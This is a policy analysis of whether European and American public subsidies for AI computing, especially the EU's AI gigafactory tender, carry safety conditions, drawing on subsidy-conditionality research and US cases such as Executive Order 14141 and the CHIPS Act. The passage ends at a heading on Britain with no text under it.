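# Safety conditions on publicly subsidised AI computing: what European subsidy programmes show

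## What is subsidised frontier compute, and what is a subsidy condition?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They usually measure it in specialised chips and hours of use. Because chips differ in speed, planners convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Frontier compute is compute on the scale needed for a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. A government subsidises frontier compute by paying for part of it, for example by helping to build a computing facility or buying time on one. A subsidy condition is a duty that a recipient accepts in return for this support.

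### Why training takes so many chips, and why governments pay

Training, the stage in which a model learns from data, consists of an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ of them, a round figure chosen for illustration. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so one chip would need roughly 8,000 years and 30,000 chips would need a little over three months. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers usually put them in one large data centre with fast links between the machines.

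This physical bulk makes compute attractive to policymakers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model, while chips are objects that an owner can count and refuse to share. A funder can therefore meter chip-hours and stop supplying them. Sastry and colleagues also caution that some specialised AI systems perform impressively with far less compute than frontier models use, and that control over large clusters does little about those systems.

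Governments subsidise frontier compute partly to widen access, since few organisations outside the big technology companies can afford a large cluster. In Europe the stated reasons also include independence from foreign suppliers. The EU's main vehicle is EuroHPC, the joint undertaking (JU) through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. It is now running a tender for AI gigafactories, which are very large AI computing facilities with part-public funding. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets a minimum size of 75,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 24,000 in JUPITER, the German supercomputer it uses as a benchmark. Private investors hesitate to finance facilities this large without assured customers. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU says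 it expects public purchases to lower the risk enough to bring in more than €20 billion of private money. It is uncertain whether European demand will fill the facilities, and the think tank Open Future, in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), calls the plan a bet on how European AI will develop.

### Forms of support, and who receives them

The recipient of a subsidy may be an operator, the firm or consortium that builds and runs a computing facility, or a developer, the firm or institute that uses the facility to train or run a model. One company can be both, but in publicly funded facilities the two are often separate, and most forms of support reach only one of them directly.

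| Form of support | What the public body provides | Who receives the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Construction grant | Money towards the chips and other equipment, paid early | The operator |
| Guaranteed purchase | A promise to buy a fixed amount of computing time over several years | The operator; then whichever developers get the purchased hours |
| Free computing time | Chip-hours at no charge | The developer |
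| Public equity or loans | Money for shares, or credit on easier terms than a bank would give | Whichever firm issues the shares or borrows |
| Cheap land or power | A site or electricity below the market price | The operator |

The first two forms can be worth the same amount. In guidance issued before the tender, EuroHPC JU described a construction grant as an upfront contribution to processors, memory, storage, networking, cooling and software, with the operator paying for the building. A guaranteed purchase would be paid over about five years. Because the operator would have to borrow in the meantime, EuroHPC planned to increase the total by the project's cost of capital. Under either form, the public side would receive a share of the facility's capacity for five years. EU law permits both. Open Future reports that EuroHPC chose the guaranteed purchase for the tender, so the operator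 must finance construction itself, with part of its future revenue secured.

A guaranteed purchase involves two transactions. First, a public body buys computing hours from an operator. Then it gives or sells those hours to developers, and if it charges less than it paid, it passes the subsidy on to them. The funder can attach different conditions to each transaction. An operator controls who enters the building, how well the site protects its customers' models from theft, and what records it keeps of large jobs. It normally cannot tell whether a customer's model would help someone build a weapon, but the developer can test for that.

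The other operator-side forms may involve no second transaction. Cheap electricity helps a developer only if the operator passes the saving on in its prices, and a safety duty that the operator has accepted binds the developer only if the operator writes it into the developer's contract. The gigafactory tender is a current example of this gap. According to Open Future, large global technology companies may buy capacity there and sell services to their own users, and those services may fall outside the facility's general sovereignty conditions.

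### Where a condition can sit

A funder can attach conditions to a subsidy at four points. An eligibility rule is a pass-or-fail test before the award. An award criterion is a quality that the funder scores to rank competing applicants. A performance condition is a duty that the recipient must meet while receiving support. Under a recovery or clawback rule, the funder takes back support already paid, after a breach or after unexpectedly high profits.

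A hypothetical contract shows how differently they work. A ministry has bought 60 million H100-hours from an operator at €2 an hour, enough to run 30,000 chips for about twelve weeks. It offers the hours free to one developer, in four equal blocks.

It begins with an eligibility rule. Every applicant must have a published policy that names the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and sets out what it will do if it finds one. Applicants without such a policy are excluded, however good their projects. The rule is easy to check, since an official only has to read a document, but officials learn little from it about whether the firm follows its policy.

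The ministry then scores the remaining applicants out of 100, with up to 20 points for the quality of their plans for safety evaluations (tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves unsafely). The first applicant gets 72 for its project and 5 for its safety plan, and the second gets 55 and 18, so the first wins by 77 to 73 despite its poor safety plan. A safety criterion affects who wins only in proportion to its weight, and the winner has to follow its plan only if the ministry writes it into the contract.

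Once the contract is running, the ministry can use performance conditions. Before the ministry releases each new block of hours, the developer must hand over evaluation results for the current model. The developer must also report any serious safety incident within three days. If the developer stops complying after the second block, the ministry withholds the remaining 30 million hours, worth €60 million. After the third block, it has only €30 million left to withhold. Its leverage shrinks as the training run nears completion, when the model is most capable.

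Suppose, finally, that a year later an auditor discovers that the developer falsified its results. The developer can't return used chip-hours, so the ministry has to claim money instead, up to the full €120 million. To do so, it needs a contract clause that allows the claim and a developer that still has the funds. A ministry that doubts either could use a holdback from the start, withholding part of each block until the developer shows that it has met its duties.

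### What scholars count as a condition

The most widely used classification of subsidy conditions comes from *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, by the economists Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023). They define a condition as a requirement to do something that the subsidy does not itself reward and that the firm may regard as a cost, such as training workers or cleaning up production. If a government subsidises exports and exports rise, the firm has simply responded to the incentive, so that does not count as a condition. By this definition, a duty to test a model trained on subsidised chips is a condition, but a duty to use the chips for AI training is not.

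They also separate requirements that officials can check before support begins, namely eligibility rules and award criteria, from those that apply during or after it. In their view, an eligibility rule counts as a condition only if firms change their behaviour to qualify. Restricting a grant to firms below a certain size does not count, because it does not change what firms do. The published safety policy in the invented contract would count if applicants wrote one to get the hours, but not if every serious applicant already had one.

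Mazzucato and Rodrik then sort conditions along four dimensions:

- the behaviour the government wants to influence: fair access to the resulting product, the direction of the firm's activity, the sharing of profits, or the reinvestment of them;
- whether the terms are fixed for everyone or open to negotiation and revision;
- how the state and the firm share losses and gains;
- whether there are measurable criteria, and who checks them.

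A duty to run safety evaluations fits best under direction, which they define as steering firms towards socially desirable goals. A duty to let outside researchers use the model falls under access. The last dimension is the hard one to apply to AI because it requires a test whose result an official can interpret.

Their cases show that conditions can accompany almost any form of support. KfW, Germany's public development bank, made low-interest loans for energy-efficient buildings and cancelled up to a quarter of the debt on a new building once experts had certified that it met the standard. In Scotland's ScotWind programme, firms seeking seabed leases for wind farms had to state how much they would spend on suppliers and where. A firm that spends less than 25 per cent of its final commitment does not get the final lease. The British government ordered Covid vaccines from AstraZeneca in advance,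 at an agreed price and on non-refundable terms, and the company agreed to supply them without profit. This case is the closest to a guaranteed purchase of computing time. The cases were chosen to illustrate the variety of conditions, not to measure their effects, so they are good evidence that governments can write such terms but weaker evidence that the terms work.

Some researchers are more sceptical that conditions on business support constrain firms. In *No Strings Attached*, Bulfone, Ergen and Kalaitzake (2022) use the term "corporate welfare" for public transfers to firms with weak conditions or none, and see the spread of such transfers as a sign that states have become weaker relative to business. They distinguish what a condition says on paper from whether it places any burden on the firm. Their clearest European example is the European Central Bank, which lent banks more than €1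 trillion at 1 per cent in 2011 and 2012 without requiring them to lend it on. Many banks bought higher-yielding government bonds and kept the difference. From 2014 the central bank offered new loans on condition that banks lend a certain share to businesses outside finance, and banks had to return money they had not used that way. Few banks took up the loans, and in early 2016 the central bank dropped this clawback because it needed borrowers more than the banks needed the loans.

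Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor (2025), in *Regulating via Conditionality*, are less critical of recent EU programmes. They find that these programmes have less comprehensive conditions than comparable American ones, and attribute this partly to the EU's small central budget, which leaves member states to hand out most of the money and set most of the terms. They treat the European Defence Fund as a partial exception because it has firm rules on where recipients are based and who controls the resulting intellectual property. Much, but not all, European support therefore comes with few conditions.

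The 2025 article also distinguishes between hard-coded and soft-coded conditions. Hard-coded conditions require a specific behaviour that officials can monitor directly, such as meeting a production quota or a safety standard. Soft-coded conditions change how a firm is run or what it must disclose, without fixing the result in advance, for example by requiring independent directors on the board or continued information sharing. For AI, a requirement to pass a particular test before release would be hard-coded, while a requirement to give the regulator incident reports and evaluation results for the next five years would be largely soft-coded. According to the article, soft-coded conditions are harder to enforce but useful in frontier industries, where nobody yet knows the right benchmarks. AI safety evaluation is such a case, since a test written into a five-year contract may be obsolete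 in its second year.

These authors define a strong condition differently. Mazzucato and Rodrik ask whether it got the firm to do something it would not otherwise have done, and then ask a much tougher question, whether the public value was worth the cost. In the 2022 paper, Bulfone and colleagues look for a real change in behaviour that the firm experiences as a cost. In the 2025 article, Bulfone and colleagues stress a public goal beyond profit and a state that can withdraw support when the firm falls short. A duty to publish a safety policy that the developer already published last year fails on every account. A duty to give independent testers a month with the model before release, or lose the remaining compute hours, would probably pass if the funder would really stop the hours. The accounts disagree about a duty that is expensive but useless, such as months of testing for abilities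 nobody thinks the model could have. This duty changes what the firm does, at a cost to the firm, so it meets the 2022 test but fails Mazzucato and Rodrik's second question. Mazzucato and Rodrik warn against long lists of demands for a related reason, because they would rather governments set the goal and let firms work out how to reach it.

### Conditions and regulations

A regulation binds everyone within its scope, while a subsidy condition binds only those who take the money. A firm that breaks a regulation usually faces a fine or a ban, whereas one that breaks a condition usually loses the benefit or has to repay it. Some conditions carry penalties that resemble fines. Under the American Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, firms that want the full value of certain clean-energy tax credits must pay construction workers the prevailing local wage. According to Bulfone and colleagues, a firm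 that breaks this rule owes $5,000 for each affected worker, or $10,000 if it did so deliberately. This penalty applies only to firms that claim the full credit.

Because accepting a subsidy is voluntary, a funder can attach conditions that no law requires. In Europe, the limits on those conditions include State aid law, the rules on selective public support to firms. A developer that finds the conditions too burdensome can instead rent chips from a commercial cloud provider, with no obligation to the funder.

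## What does Europe already require of the AI computing it pays for?

Europe attaches many conditions to the AI computing it pays for, most of them about who owns a facility, where its data stay and which countries its users come from. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) authorises EuroHPC to support gigafactories and sets the main terms. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) explains those terms to bidders in detail, including chip counts, ownership rules and a long scoring system. EuroHPC looks closely at cybersecurity, but neither text requires developers to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

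### What the public money buys

EuroHPC and national governments are offering to buy computing time from gigafactories that companies have yet to build. They have split the tender into two lots.

| | Lot 1 (medium-scale) | Lot 2 (large-scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in the first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
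| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

One or more participating countries must at least match the EU's money. A Lot 1 facility would therefore open with about as many chips as JUPITER has now, backed by €200 million of public purchases. Only the first phase, €1 billion of EU money across the seven projects, is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

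The EU's share is also capped at 17 per cent of the facility's IT capital cost, which includes chips, storage, networks, racks, cooling and system software, but not the building or running costs. To receive the full €100 million, a Lot 1 consortium therefore has to spend at least €588 million on this equipment in the first phase. With the matching national money, public funders buy computing time worth up to about a third of the equipment's cost. EuroHPC JU puts the total investment at €4–5 billion or more per gigafactory, so private partners pay most of the cost.

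After signing, a consortium has up to 18 months to install and configure the first phase. Public payments start only after the facility passes a technical audit, and they run for five years. In June, officials at EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) outlined a contract under which the operator claims payment at the end of each quarter for that quarter's services. If the operator delivers evenly, the EU's €100 million comes to €5 million a quarter, with the same amount again from national funds. EuroHPC itself carries out a further audit after the expansion. Both audits check whether the machines are in place and working.

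The public purchase covers only a small part of each facility's capacity. At €2 per H100-hour, the price in the hypothetical contract described earlier, the first €200 million for a Lot 1 facility would buy 100 million hours. That is enough to run about 2,300 chips for five years, or 9 per cent of the minimum 25,000. The real share will depend on the prices that consortia bid. About half of the public hours in the first Lot 1 contract, and about 40 per cent in Lot 2, will go to ready-made AI services, such as hosted models that a public office can use without its own specialists. The operator sells the rest of its capacity commercially. A safety condition on the public hours would therefore not cover most of the models that developers train in a gigafactory. To cover the rest, a funder has to bind the operator for the whole site.

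The deadline for Lot 2 passed on 3 December 2026. Both lots were originally due on 12 November, but on 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the Lot 1 deadline to February so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments. A bid is eligible only if the host country has formally promised its share of the funding. In March, EAIF, an association of European AI businesses, had complained in a letter that the timetable was a significant challenge for national governments (EAIF, 2026). EuroHPC JU explained before the call opened that a government pays nothing if its bidders lose. The June timetable allowed about seven weeks after closing for checks and expert evaluation, so EuroHPC JU could rank the Lot 2 bids early in 2027.

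### Ownership, data and staff

The strictest conditions apply to the coordinator, the company that leads the consortium. It must have its registered office and headquarters in the EU, and EU owners must control it. EuroHPC JU defines control broadly, to include majority ownership through any chain of companies, special voting rights, the make-up of the board, and commercial or financial ties that give decisive influence. An American investor with a small stake and a right to veto the budget could therefore disqualify a coordinator.

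This rule has a written definition and unusually complete enforcement. A bidder files an ownership declaration with its tender, and the Research Executive Agency, which runs such checks for EU programmes, examines the supporting documents. A company that refuses to supply them becomes ineligible. The condition still applies after the award, and the coordinator must report any change of control immediately. If a company from an ineligible country takes over a contractor, EuroHPC may have to end the contract.

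The rules for other members of the consortium are looser. They and their subcontractors may come from any OECD country and from several others that have technology agreements with the EU. Eligible countries include the United States, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. But no consortium may subcontract core technical operations or data processing to an entity established outside the EU. The site must be in a member state, and staff working in the EU must run the critical systems.

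Data from the facility's core operations must also stay in the EU, under the jurisdiction of a member state. This includes logs and metadata, the records of who did what and when. EuroHPC rejects bids that do not meet these minimum requirements, and the consortium must meet them throughout the contract. To rank bids, EuroHPC also scores how well each bidder plans to meet many of the requirements.

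Several of the security requirements bear directly on AI safety, because someone who steals a trained model can use it without any restrictions its developer imposed. EuroHPC expects certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or a dated plan to obtain it. Bidders must also describe encryption, tamper-evident logs and isolated environments for sensitive work. The specifications do not mention theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as a separate risk, but these measures would make such theft harder.

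### The exemption for large customers

EuroHPC allows consortia to sign up anchor customers, large buyers whose long contracts make a project easier to finance. These can include hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud services. EuroHPC lets them keep operational autonomy over the capacity they rent, and the exemption that Open Future noted frees them from data residency requirements as well as the general sovereignty conditions. An American cloud company could therefore rent chips in a gigafactory and use them to serve its own customers, subject to ordinary EU law but not to the stricter rules that bind the rest of the site.

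Before the call opened, EAIF had objected that this idea would give publicly funded capacity to the companies whose dominance the programme aims to reduce. It wanted priority for European start-ups, small firms and research institutions, and prior approval of every allocation to a non-EU entity. EuroHPC met these demands only in part. It asks bidders for a time-bound plan to widen their customer base, and it requires prior approval only for agreements with non-EU entities that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security.

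The exemption does not cover user screening. An operator must screen access requests across the entire facility, and EuroHPC JU states that this duty covers capacity that hyperscalers manage or resell, whatever their commercial arrangements. This is the best precedent in the tender for a safety condition, because the duty applies to final users even when they get access through a commercial reseller that is exempt from other rules. A duty to identify everyone who rents enough chips for a large training run could work the same way.

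The screening is much narrower than a safety check. In June EuroHPC JU described it as a way to admit only users from "like-minded countries", with the consortium doing the monitoring. The later specifications describe a global user base and let each bidder design its own screening mechanism, which evaluators then score. Concerns about non-EU entities and the EU's strategic interests trigger closer review. A European start-up training a model able to help with cyberattacks could easily pass this screening, because nobody has to ask what it is training.

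### Oversight and the contract

Each gigafactory will have a public governance body, made up of one representative of the European Commission and one from each national authority that buys time there. The consortium manages the facility, but the Council of the European Union reserved some decisions for this body's prior approval:

- access agreements with non-EU entities that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security;
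- substantial changes to the facility's legal and financial structure or control, including moving critical assets out of the EU;
- a significant change in the facility's strategic purpose.

The body also monitors what kinds of users the facility admits and how it screens them. If it finds the screening weak, it may suggest additional measures. None of its veto powers concerns the safety of a model. A consortium could sell months of computing time to a European developer with a poor safety record without asking the body, unless the deal changed the facility's purpose.

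By 31 January each year, the company that hosts the gigafactory must also send EuroHPC's Governing Board an audit report and data on how users used the EU's access time in the previous financial year. The report would help the Board spot a company that used its hours for something other than the approved project. But the requirement covers only the EU's hours, not the commercial use that makes up most of the facility's capacity. The regulation also does not name an auditor or require information about the models.

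The consortium takes on these duties through a Framework Contract, the form EuroHPC has chosen for the hosting agreement that the regulation requires. Under EuroHPC's preliminary June outline, the contract lasts 78 months and limits public purchases to €1 billion for a Lot 1 facility and €2 billion for a Lot 2 facility. EuroHPC and the national authorities then sign smaller contracts under it for specific amounts of time. The operator may not move the chips to another site without EuroHPC's agreement. If the chips come from the United States, the operator must also respect any American restrictions on their use, so a gigafactory contract may carry limits set by the US government on what customers do with the chips. Article I.18 of the contract supports the rule on prior approval of non-EU users.

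More important for safety, the outline lets the public buyers allocate, resell, sublicense or redistribute the hours they have bought. They can choose which developers receive public computing time and set their own terms for them. EuroHPC has less freedom with operators. Bidders accept the published model contract when they submit a tender, so EuroHPC would find it hard to add a large new safety duty for consortia that have already bid.

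EuroHPC has several ways to respond to a breach. It can exclude or fine a bidder that made false declarations. It pays in arrears, so an operator that delivers no service in a quarter has nothing to claim for. Its largest threat is to withhold money for the expansion, which it will fund only if the consortium has met its contractual objectives and obligations. That phase accounts for four-fifths of the planned EU money. However, the money also depends on a future budget, so the threat is weaker if the consortium doubts the money will arrive.

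The specifications leave damages and the suspension of payments to the contract. The June outline describes neither and gives no grounds for termination, though it names the EU courts that would hear disputes about termination. EuroHPC has written such remedies before. The draft hosting agreement for mid-range supercomputers from EuroHPC JU (2022) had separate sections on the consequences of non-compliance, liability, termination by EuroHPC and liquidated damages (sums fixed in advance for a breach). A gigafactory differs because private partners own most of it and the public side is one customer among several. As a customer, the public side can refuse to pay for bad service, but it has less say over how the supplier treats everyone else.

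### How much safety counts in the scoring

EuroHPC ranks bids in two parts. In Part 1, evaluators give each bid a quality score out of 100, based on technical quality (40 per cent), potential impact (20 per cent) and financial feasibility (40 per cent). In Part 2, the quality score counts for half of the total, the facility's scale and services for a quarter, and the price for a quarter.

The closest thing to a safety criterion is a technical item called "quality of service, including security/cybersecurity and trustworthiness". It is worth 15 of the 100 technical points. Technical points make up 40 per cent of Part 1, and Part 1 makes up half of the final score, so the item accounts for 6 per cent of Part 1 and 3 per cent of the final score.

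| Item | Maximum points | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|
| Price of public computing time | 100 of 100 for price | 25% |
| Financial feasibility | 100 of 100 for finance | 20% |
| Number of chips | 50 of 100 for scale and services | 12.5% |
| Ready-made AI services, including trust and safety tools | 25 of 100 for scale and services | 6.25% |
| EU added value, including sovereignty | 60 of 100 for impact | 6% |
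| Service quality, security and trustworthiness | 15 of 100 for technical quality | 3% |
| Sustainability and energy efficiency | 10 of 100 for technical quality | 2% |

The 3 per cent overstates the weight of AI safety, because the item also covers user support, the location and qualifications of staff, user screening, and protection from foreign courts and governments. Under "trustworthiness", EuroHPC JU asks for an information security system, encryption, secure environments for sensitive work, and a plan for moving to encryption methods that quantum computers cannot break. EuroHPC JU also scores compliance with the AI Act, but evaluators have no reason to ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether its developer would notice.

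The security item can have little effect on the ranking. Suppose that one consortium earns all 15 points and a rival earns 9, the lowest mark that EuroHPC accepts. The gap of 6 technical points is worth 6 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 1.2 points in the final score. The price formula gives the cheapest bid 100 points and a bid that is 5 per cent more expensive about 95.2, which also makes a difference of 1.2 points in the final score. The weaker consortium could therefore cancel its rival's advantage on security by offering the lowest price, about 5 per cent below its rival's. In Lot 1 it could do the same by adding 6,000 H100-equivalents to its first phase, as long as the total stayed below 50,000, above which extra capacity earns no more points. The item still matters more than its weight suggests, because EuroHPC rejects any bid that scores below 9 on it.

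Safety also appears among the services for public users. The item for ready-made AI services covers hosted models, tools for building applications, and trust and regulatory services. This last group includes guardrails (filters that block harmful requests or answers), safety compliance tools and ways of auditing AI systems against the AI Act. The specifications do not fix how evaluators should divide the points between these headings. Both items together make up 9.25 per cent of the final score, and the share for safety is much lower. A consortium earns the service points by offering safety tools, which users can leave switched off.

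EuroHPC's energy criterion, by contrast, comes with a numerical guide for evaluators. The guide is based partly on power usage effectiveness, the facility's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers. A ratio of 1.10 or less is excellent and one above 1.25 is poor. Energy has a smaller weight than security, but two evaluators who read the same bid should give it nearly the same energy mark, and an inspector can check the figure later with a meter. AI safety has no agreed number of this kind, so raising the weight of a vague safety item would give evaluators more discretion without making the winner's promises easier to verify.

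### What applies to the AI models

Neither the gigafactory article of the regulation nor the tender specifications requires safety evaluations or the reporting of AI incidents. If a developer discovered halfway through training that its model could find and exploit software flaws far better than expected, it would not have to tell the operator or EuroHPC under these rules, and the operator would not have to ask. EuroHPC does expect facilities to align with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which has its own reporting rules for serious cyber incidents. Those rules could require a report of a break-in at the data centre, but not of a dangerous discovery about a customer's model.

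The tender does require compliance with the AI Act, both as a general obligation and in several scored items. By Mazzucato and Rodrik's standard, this barely counts as a condition, because a law-abiding firm doesn't have to change anything to qualify. The requirement also fits the contract awkwardly, because the Act's duties for the most powerful models fall mainly on the companies that develop them, while the Framework Contract binds the consortium that runs the building. The requirement has some use if it gives EuroHPC a contractual claim when the operator's own AI services break the law.

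The rules also do not confine gigafactories to civilian work. EuroHPC JU describes them as able to support dual-use projects, which have both civilian and military applications, and gives defence-related research as an example of a sensitive workload. It addresses these workloads through extra physical and digital security, and leaves classified information outside the required scope. These safeguards protect the project from outsiders but do not require anyone to consider whether the project itself is dangerous.

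### Who receives the public hours, and on what terms

The Council of the European Union left EuroHPC's Governing Board to set the terms for the EU's share of the computing hours. The Commission, 38 participating states and three private members sit on the Board. It must admit users from the EU and from countries associated with certain EU programmes. It must give free access to public bodies, to small firms and scale-ups for private innovation work, and to industrial users for research and innovation funded or given a quality label by certain EU programmes. It must also reserve some capacity for EU-funded research projects and correct any serious imbalance between types of user.

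These rules determine who pays and who goes first. They do not link access to how a developer handles risk, and any ethics checks come from elsewhere. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has its own ethics review and was designed for civil research, so projects that come through it have already had some scrutiny, while a start-up that qualifies because of its size may have had none. The Board can set conditions for the EU's hours without any change to the tender or the model contract. It could, for example, ask every user who wants more than a certain number of hours for a safety plan.

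The smaller AI Factories, which are publicly supported centres built around supercomputers, work on a similar division between host countries and the EU. EuroHPC JU counts 19 of them in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion. The Council authorised the gigafactories because it expects the most advanced AI Factories to produce mainly mid-range models. An AI Factory can grow into a gigafactory, in which case EuroHPC counts the EU support the factory has already received towards the 17 per cent ceiling. Member states may also lend EuroHPC some of their own time on AI Factories or gigafactories. The lent time becomes EU access time, and EuroHPC must use it mainly for the research and innovation of start-ups and small firms.

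The EU's most direct support for frontier models comes from the same regulation, which lets EuroHPC run EU-wide competitions for European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". Winners receive free computing time on AI Factories or gigafactories, and member states can add more hours. The public hours in a gigafactory are spread over five years on machines that also run commercial work, so EuroHPC asks operators to provide a single large block of chips for such projects when the public buyers need one. Operators have to do this only on a best-efforts basis, so a winning developer could still have to wait for its chips.

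The regulation's main condition is that winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, researchers and businesses across Europe. In Mazzucato and Rodrik's classification this is a condition on access, and it gives the public something in return for free computing. It does not specify whether "open" means that developers must publish the weights, and it does not require any safety evaluation before release. Once a developer publishes the weights, others can copy them and remove the safeguards, and no funder can recall them. EuroHPC would therefore have to require the tests before release, while the developer still needed its remaining computing hours.

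## Has any government tied safety duties to AI computing support?

The United States did so on paper for about six months in 2025. President Biden offered companies federal land for data centres on terms that included security standards and government testing of AI models. President Trump revoked the terms before any of the centres was due to open. The US also subsidises chip factories under stricter conditions, but these concern rival countries and money. Britain offers free time on public supercomputers under detailed rules, but none of them covers dangerous abilities in AI models.

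### The offer of federal land

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, on 14 January 2025. He told the Departments of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three sites that could hold a frontier AI data centre. The departments were to choose companies by the end of June and speed up permits, so that construction could begin by January 2026 and the sites could run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

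The companies would have paid almost all the costs, including new clean power, environmental reviews and rent at fair market value, so the offer was hardly a subsidy in the sense used so far. They would have gained a suitable site, help with the grid connection and faster permits.

Each applicant had to describe the AI training it planned to do at the site and its proposed security measures, including who would have access. The departments then had to consider at least sixteen matters when they picked winners, among them financing, labour standards, energy efficiency, and "safety and security measures, including cybersecurity". Biden set no weights, so it is impossible to say how much a good safety plan would have helped. The more specific duties were in the lease. A company that owned or operated a data centre on one of these sites would have had to:

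- follow security standards for its buildings, equipment, data and model weights, which the government's AI Safety Institute would help to select;
- sign a memorandum of understanding with the institute to facilitate evaluations of models for national-security and other significant risks;
- work with the government on regular assessments of what the models meant for national security;
- report who had invested in the facility and its models, and keep out anyone the departments rejected on security grounds.

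The evaluation term covered any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site, which is much broader than anything in the EU gigafactory tender. But the data centre's owner or operator had to sign the memorandum, and Biden's order expressly allowed other companies to do the work there. A cloud company that leased the land and rented its chips to developers would therefore have signed a memorandum about models it did not control. The gigafactories have the same gap between operator and developer.

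A memorandum of understanding also tends to be a statement of intent that is hard to enforce. The lease terms contained no list of tests, no pass mark and no duty to delay a release or report an incident. By contrast, Biden ordered the Defense Department to issue regulations within a year to protect computing hardware, with penalties for breaches and an annual review, and told the Energy Department to impose much the same rules. In Bulfone and colleagues' terms, hardware security would have been hard-coded and model evaluation soft-coded.

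Trump revoked all this on 23 July 2025, in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order keeps federal land on offer and directs the Commerce Department to offer financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy a project's output). A data centre can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The order has no terms on model evaluation or the protection of model weights, so American companies can now get more support with fewer duties.

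Officials explained the change in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which criticises "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). That objection does not concern evaluations, which may have been dropped mainly because they were in the same document. The episode is evidence that a government can draft such terms, but the first data centres were years from full operation, so it gives no evidence on whether developers would have cooperated or whether the institute could have done the testing.

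### The CHIPS Act and the Intel deal

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funds American semiconductor factories. Its strictest conditions are meant to stop recipients from helping China, Russia, Iran and North Korea make advanced chips. NIST, the US standards agency that wrote the detailed rules, describes two of these conditions in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The first, the "expansion clawback", lasts ten years from the award. During that time a recipient may not build a new chip factory in one of these countries or enlarge an existing one by more than 5 per cent, with some exceptions for older types of chip. The government records each factory's initial capacity in the contract, usually in wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) per year. If a company's Chinese plant had a recorded capacity of a million wafers a year, the company could add production lines for 40,000 more,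 but adding 60,000 would be a breach, and the government could recover the whole grant.

The "technology clawback" forbids a recipient from knowingly doing joint research with certain foreign entities, or licensing technology to them, in fields that raise national-security concerns. If it does, the government recovers the full award. If a parent or sister company does the forbidden research, the government can demand a mitigation agreement and recover up to the full award. A safety duty on an AI developer would need a similar rule, since the developer could otherwise move a risky project to a subsidiary that had received no public compute.

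The Commerce Department added further conditions in its contracts with individual companies. Intel's contract, signed in November 2024, tied payments to project milestones. Intel also had to share part of any free cash flow (roughly, cash left after running costs and investment) that a project earned above set thresholds.

Nine months later the Trump administration renegotiated. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a stock-market filing about the deal of 22 August, the government agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion of the grant early, and $3.2 billion under a separate CHIPS programme, Secure Enclave, on that programme's own terms. In return it would get up to 433 million Intel shares. Five days later the two sides amended the old contract, and Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the amendment lists the changes.

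| Condition | After August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Payments depend on project milestones | Dropped; Intel certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs |
| Government receives a share of high cash flows | Dropped |
| Workforce policies | Dropped, except where the law requires them |
| Limits on expanding chipmaking in certain countries | Kept |
| Limits on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
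| No use of the award for dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| Limits on selling control to prohibited buyers | Kept |

Congress had written both clawbacks into the Act, according to the Federal Register notice of the final rule, and Intel describes the limits on its use of the award as requirements of the Act. The administration could give up the profit share by signing an amendment, but it could not waive a statute that way. This suggests that a safety duty would last longer in legislation than in a contract. Politics may also explain part of the result, because the surviving conditions are mostly about China, and an administration that wanted tougher terms against China had no reason to drop them.

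Share ownership did not replace the lost conditions. Intel announced in a press release (I-Connect007, *Intel, Trump Administration Reach Historic Agreement to Accelerate American Technology*) that the government would have no board seat and no governance or information rights. It also said the deal would end the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received, though according to its filing on the amendment, the government may still recover money for breaches of the surviving restrictions. With limited exceptions, the government must vote as Intel's board recommends. A public investor that accepted these terms from an AI developer would have no special right to see a safety evaluation.

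One new term gives Intel a financial reason to keep majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other firms. The government holds warrants that let it buy about another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in the foundry business falls below 51 per cent. If the market price were well above $20 at that point, a sale of the foundry would cost Intel's other shareholders money, and the government would not have to prove any wrongdoing.

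### Free computing time in Britain

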